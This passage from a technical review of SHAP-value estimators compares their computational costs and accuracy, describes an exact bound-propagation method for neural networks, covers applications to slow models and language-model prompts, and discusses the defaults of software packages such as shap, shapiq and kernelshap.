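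ShapleyOG performed less well on some models with 20 or fewer features. On a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, its average rank among the seven estimators was between 3.1 and 3.4 at every budget. Rundel and colleagues don't know which properties of a model cause this.

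## Costs compared and estimators tested against exact values (2026)

Most comparisons of estimators count coalitions, but what takes time is model calls, each of which runs the model on one row. The time needed to explain a set of predictions is

total time = P × (m × R × c + q)

where P is the number of predictions, m the number of coalitions for each prediction, R the number of background rows, c the time for one model call and q the time to solve one regression.

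Explaining 1,000 predictions with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows takes 1,000 × 2,000 × 100 = 200 million model calls, or about 56 hours at a thousand calls a second. With 20 features, each regression takes roughly 2,000 × 20² = 800,000 multiplications, so all 1,000 regressions add only about a second. Including every two- and three-feature interaction multiplies the regression work by about 4,600, which is still little compared with 56 hours. But if the model ran a million rows a second, its calls would take only 200 seconds, and the regressions could take longer.

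Halving the number of predictions, coalitions or background rows halves the number of calls. Better sampling and better surrogates reduce the number of coalitions needed. Using fewer background rows adds an error that more coalitions can't remove.

### Splitting the calls between coalitions and background rows

Background rows are usually a sample from a larger dataset, so the SHAP values depend on which rows the sample contains.

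Suppose half of the background rows in the running example are (0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 0, 0). The SHAP value of A is 7 against the first kind of row and 0 against the second, so its value for the whole dataset is the average, 3.5, and the variance between rows is 12.25. Permutation sampling adds its own error. Averaged over the two kinds of row, A contributes 2 if it comes before B and 5 if it comes after, which gives a variance of 2.25 per order.

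If k orders all use the same R background rows, the variance of the estimate is approximately

2.25/k + 12.25/R

The table shows the typical error for A when the budget allows about 10,000 combinations of an order and a row.

| Orders | Background rows | Typical error for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | The same 10 for every order | 1.11 |
| 100 | The same 100 for every order | 0.38 |
| 43 | The same 233 for every order | 0.32 |
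| 10 | The same 1,000 for every order | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | A new row for each order | 0.04 |

With shared background rows, the best split between coalitions and rows makes their contributions to the variance equal. KernelSHAP users can estimate the contribution from coalitions using batches of coalitions, as Covert and Lee do, and the contribution from rows by repeating the calculation with different background rows. Even at the best split, halving the error takes 16 times as many model calls, because the numbers of coalitions and rows must both increase fourfold.

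Drawing a new row for each order avoids this. Every call then reduces both errors, so halving the total error takes only four times as many calls. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's original algorithm worked this way.

A user may also deliberately choose 100 rows as a comparison group and want SHAP values relative to exactly those rows. The rows then add no error if every order uses all of them. With 100 orders, the typical error in the example falls from 0.38 to 0.15, but 10,000 orders with one random row each give a smaller error of 0.04.

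### Noise in the value function

Drawing new rows makes v noisy, since two evaluations of the same coalition can give different results. How much this noise matters depends on the estimator.

Permutation sampling can use the same background row throughout an order, so the row's effect largely cancels when the program subtracts one value of v from another. In the example, C adds 3 whichever row the program draws, so its estimate has no error. If each value of v instead had independent noise with variance s², the noise would add 2s² to the variance of every contribution.

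KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP enter each v(S) into the regression separately, so noise in v(S) acts like an extra gap between v and the fitted function. When each coalition gets a new background row, the variance of KernelSHAP's estimate for C rises from 1.5 to 12.5 per draw. The noise adds no bias if its average is zero, because for a given set of coalitions the estimates are weighted sums of the values of v.

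New rows are still the better choice for KernelSHAP in this example because they multiply the variance for C by about eight, while sharing 100 rows multiplies the number of calls by 100. Shared rows can be better for a model without interactions. They give the exact SHAP values for those rows from a few coalitions, whereas new rows add noise to a regression that would otherwise have no error.

A tree surrogate can fit noise as if it were interactions. Cross-fitting stops this from biasing the estimates, but no surrogate can predict the noise in the value of a coalition it hasn't seen, so the remainder is at least as large as the noise. The advantage of trees over a linear fit therefore shrinks as the noise grows. A trained explainer averages the noise over its training examples. TreeSHAP has no such noise because it calculates v exactly for the given background data.

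Some errors in v are the same every time the program evaluates a coalition. For instance, if a second model estimates the conditional distribution badly, its errors remain even after the program has evaluated every coalition.

### Choosing between the estimators

In this table, n is the number of features. "Outputs" means that the method only needs to run the model.

| Method | Access | Evaluations of v | Bias | Error | Suitable setting |
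|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Outputs | About n per order, or 2n with its reverse | None | Variance falls as 1/k for k orders; reversed orders are exact for two-feature interactions | Simple, unbiased estimates; noisy v |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | At least n − 1 different coalitions, usually hundreds or thousands | Small, shrinks with budget | Depends on what a linear function misses; pairing usually helps | Any model with a moderate number of features |
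| Leverage SHAP | Outputs | As for KernelSHAP | Small, shrinks with budget | As for KernelSHAP, usually lower with many features | Any model with many features |
| Surrogate methods | Outputs | Tens per feature for trees | None with cross-fitting and a correction; otherwise depends on the method | Depends on what the surrogate misses | Slow models with strong interactions |
| TreeSHAP | The trees' structure | No sampling | None for its own value function | Rounding only | Tree ensembles |
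| Trained explainers | Outputs and training rows | Many in training, none per prediction | Depends on the trained network | Fixed after training | Many predictions from a model that rarely changes |

TreeSHAP is the obvious choice for a tree ensemble. At the speed Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018, its path-dependent version would explain the 1,000 predictions in 80 seconds, compared with 56 hours of model calls. For other models, the choice among the remaining methods depends on their accuracy, but until 2026 researchers had few exact values for neural networks to test them against.

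### Exact values and bounds for neural networks

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact SHAP values for neural networks without evaluating every coalition. They use techniques from neural network verification, which proves statements about all the inputs in a region, for example that no small change to an image alters its classification.

The main tool is *bound propagation*, which passes limits on the inputs through every layer of a network. This gives a range that is certain to contain the network's output, although the range may be wider than necessary. For example, suppose a network computes x₁ − x₂ and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the difference is between −1 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 1.

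To apply this to SHAP, the algorithm groups coalitions into *branches*. A branch contains every coalition that includes certain features and excludes certain others, while the remaining features can be present or absent. For feature i, the calculation is as follows:

1. Start with one branch that contains every coalition without i.
2. Use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit for i's marginal contribution to any coalition in the branch.
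3. Multiply each limit by the branch's total Shapley weight, and add the results over all branches. The SHAP value must be between the two sums.
4. Choose a branch and a feature whose presence is still open. Split the branch into the coalitions with that feature and those without it, and return to step 2.

If a branch includes r features and excludes s − r others, its total weight is

r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

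This is the chance that, in a random order, all the included features come before i and all the excluded ones come after it.

In the running example with a reference row of zeros, A's marginal contribution is between 4 and 10, so its SHAP value must be too. Splitting on B gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. A always contributes 4 in the branch without B and 10 in the branch with it, so its SHAP value is exactly 7, and the algorithm does not need to split on C. Splitting on C first would have left both branches with limits of 4 and 10.

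Boetius and colleagues split the branch that contributes most to the uncertainty, using the feature to which the marginal contribution could be most sensitive. The full algorithm bounds v itself, so the same branches can be used for every feature. For a linear model, bounds on the marginal contribution can give the exact answer without any splitting. In the worst case, splitting continues until every branch contains a single coalition, and the algorithm does no less work than full enumeration.

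### Which networks the algorithm can handle

Boetius and colleagues tested small networks with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, using 100 background rows. They explained ten predictions per dataset, with a limit of 600 seconds per calculation. The table gives median times for their algorithm and for the SHAP package's full enumeration. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds differs from the true value by at most 10% of the network's output.

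| Dataset (features) | Full enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (20) | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom (22) | Out of memory | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default (23) | Out of memory | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars (25) | Out of memory | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults (27) | Out of memory | 37 s | 322 s | Not reached |
| Breast cancer (30) | Out of memory | 49 s | 322 s | Not reached |
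| Annealing (38) | Out of memory | 269 s | Not reached | Not reached |
| Sonar (60) | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Full enumeration was faster up to 20 features. Above that, it ran out of graphics memory, though processing the coalitions in smaller batches could avoid this. For the mushroom data, full enumeration means running a network with eight hidden neurons about 419 million times, which is a large but feasible computation. The new algorithm's advantage is clearer at 60 features, where evaluating all 10¹⁸ coalitions is impractical.

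With 60 features, bounds within 10% can identify only the most important ones, since each feature would account for less than 2% of the output if all shared it equally. Bounds this wide often can't determine whether a smaller SHAP value is positive or negative. In a separate run on one sonar prediction, 400 seconds of computation narrowed the bounds to within 1.13%.

The algorithm's running time doesn't depend only on the number of features. It failed to reach useful bounds on three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features, but on an image of a handwritten digit it found exact values for 64 patches in 34 seconds, because v was constant across many coalitions. Absent patches were set to zero.

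Running time also depends less on the size of the network than on the complexity of the function it computes. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues increased the single hidden layer from one neuron to 32,768, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks classified every mushroom correctly, so they had probably learned similar functions. Replacing the piecewise-linear neurons in the original eight-neuron network with smooth tanh neurons raised the time to compute exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

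Wider bounds before the first split went with more branches (a correlation of 0.956 on logarithmic scales), so a user can predict a failure early.

### Estimators on neural networks

Boetius and colleagues had exact values for networks of up to 25 features, so they could measure the errors of sampling methods directly. They used the dataset's average row as the only reference row and ran each estimator 100 times. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been in earlier tests on tree models and smaller problems. Linear MSR, the cross-fitted version of Leverage SHAP, performed almost the same.

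Tree MSR's accuracy relative to the other two estimators varied widely by dataset. Results on obesity and cars resembled those on mushroom, results on steel faults resembled those on German credit, and results on credit default differed from both groups. Exact values were unavailable for steel faults, so Boetius and colleagues measured errors against the bounds, which somewhat understates every estimator's error.

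They also compared their algorithm with KernelSHAP and Tree MSR for computing very accurate values. They increased each estimator's sample size until the GPU ran out of memory, and neither matched the accuracy of the verified values. On the mushroom data, it took 346 seconds to run KernelSHAP 100 times at the largest sample size to measure how much its estimates varied, compared with 25 seconds to compute exact values.

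That comparison overstates the time the estimators need. Covert and Lee's batches give KernelSHAP's variance from a single run, which would take about 3.5 seconds here. Sampling is still faster when an approximate answer is enough, but it can't guarantee an error below a given limit.

### Why tests on tree models may favour tree surrogates

Tree MSR had the lowest average error in Witter and colleagues' tests, but the models explained in the larger tests were tree ensembles, for which v has a special form.

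For one tree and one reference row, a split has no effect on the value function v if the row being explained and the reference row take the same branch, and otherwise it becomes a test of whether the split's feature is present. So v is itself a tree, no deeper than the original, whose inputs are ones and zeros that record which features are present.

The disease model from 2018 is a simple case. For a patient with both symptoms and a reference patient with neither, v is 80 if fever and cough are both present and 0 otherwise. A surrogate tree with two splits can reproduce this exactly. Tree MSR fits trees of this kind, so when the model is a tree ensemble, it can match the value function exactly or closely. A neural network's value function generally doesn't have this form, and a tree may need many splits to approximate a smooth change in the output.

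Boetius and colleagues note that Tree MSR's volatility wasn't apparent from earlier results on large tree models, but they don't test whether the type of model explains the difference. That explanation seems incomplete, because Regression MSR with trees also beat Leverage SHAP on the two neural networks in Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison. The interactions a model has learned, and the number of coalitions available to fit them, may matter as much as whether the model is a tree.

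### When each evaluation takes seconds

Evaluating v once takes more than ten seconds in *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much each variable distorts a comparison between treated and untreated patients. For example, doctors may give a treatment mainly to sicker patients, which makes the treatment look less effective than it is. v(S) is the negative of the distortion that remains after an analyst adjusts for the variables in S.

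Every coalition requires new predictions from TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a table of examples and makes predictions without further training. Evaluating all 2,048 coalitions of 11 variables took seven and a half hours, and a run of Regression MSR with 128 coalitions took 27 minutes, or about 13 seconds per coalition in both cases. The estimator's own calculations hardly affect these times, so accuracy for a given number of coalitions matters most.

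Brockschmidt and colleagues compared three estimators on simulated data with known confounders, variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. With 1,024 coalitions, Regression MSR and KernelSHAP gave the confounders a much larger share of the total attribution than plain maximum sample reuse did. Both methods also ranked more confounders at the top, and their advantage grew with the number of variables. This fits the theory, since the error of maximum sample reuse grows with the size of v.

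The test measures whether an estimator finds the right variables, so an estimator could rank every confounder correctly and still give inaccurate SHAP values. Leverage SHAP was not among the three methods. With 200 variables, the results improved as the budget grew but remained worse than on smaller problems.

### Calls to a language model

When the features are the words or sentences of a language model's prompt, there are no background rows and each coalition usually takes one model call. This leaves the whole budget for coalitions, but each call may take a second or more.

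ProxySPEX (Butler et al., 2025) addresses this setting. For a 256-word prompt, the SHAP package's default budget would require 2,560 calls, or about 43 minutes at one second per call. ProxySPEX tends to be more accurate than KernelSHAP at budgets up to about five calls per feature (1,280 calls, or 21 minutes, for this prompt). With a larger budget, a method that corrects its surrogate's errors is the safer choice. Using sentences rather than words as features would further reduce the number of calls but make the explanation less detailed.

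ShapleyOG also suits slow models, but its tests covered at most 111 features, so they don't show how well it would handle a 256-word prompt.

Without a penalty, KernelSHAP's regression needs at least n − 1 different coalitions to determine separate values for n features. An example in the documentation of Interpreto, a Python library for explaining language models, treats each word as a feature and uses 20 altered versions of the text. That is too few for an unpenalized regression if the text is longer than 21 words.

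If the model samples its answers, the same prompt can also produce different values of v. Using the probability of one fixed answer as the output avoids this noise.

### Software defaults

The example budget of 2,000 coalitions is close to the SHAP package's default for KernelSHAP, which is 2,088 for 20 features. The SHAP documentation describes this default as the number of times to re-evaluate the model for each prediction, which is easy to misread because each re-evaluation runs the model on every background row. Alibi's documentation describes the same default more clearly, as a number of feature subsets.

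By default, the tabular explainer in shapiq computes ordinary Shapley values with the interventional value function, and its automatic setting selects KernelSHAP to estimate them. The KernelSHAP class leaves pairing off by default, but turning it on is worthwhile for most models because it usually reduces the error.

The class also lets users set the probability of each coalition size. Giving equal probabilities to sizes 1 to n − 1 produces the same size distribution as sampling by leverage. shapiq's list of estimators includes Regression MSR, ProxySPEX and unbiased KernelSHAP, but has no separate entry for Leverage SHAP.

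ModelOriented's R package kernelshap draws 200 background rows at random if the user supplies none and the data to explain has more than 200 rows. Its developers advise against exact calculation for more than ten features. With ten features and 200 background rows, explaining a single prediction exactly already takes 204,400 model runs. For larger problems, the package samples until the estimates are precise enough and reports standard errors, which don't include the error from using only 200 background rows.
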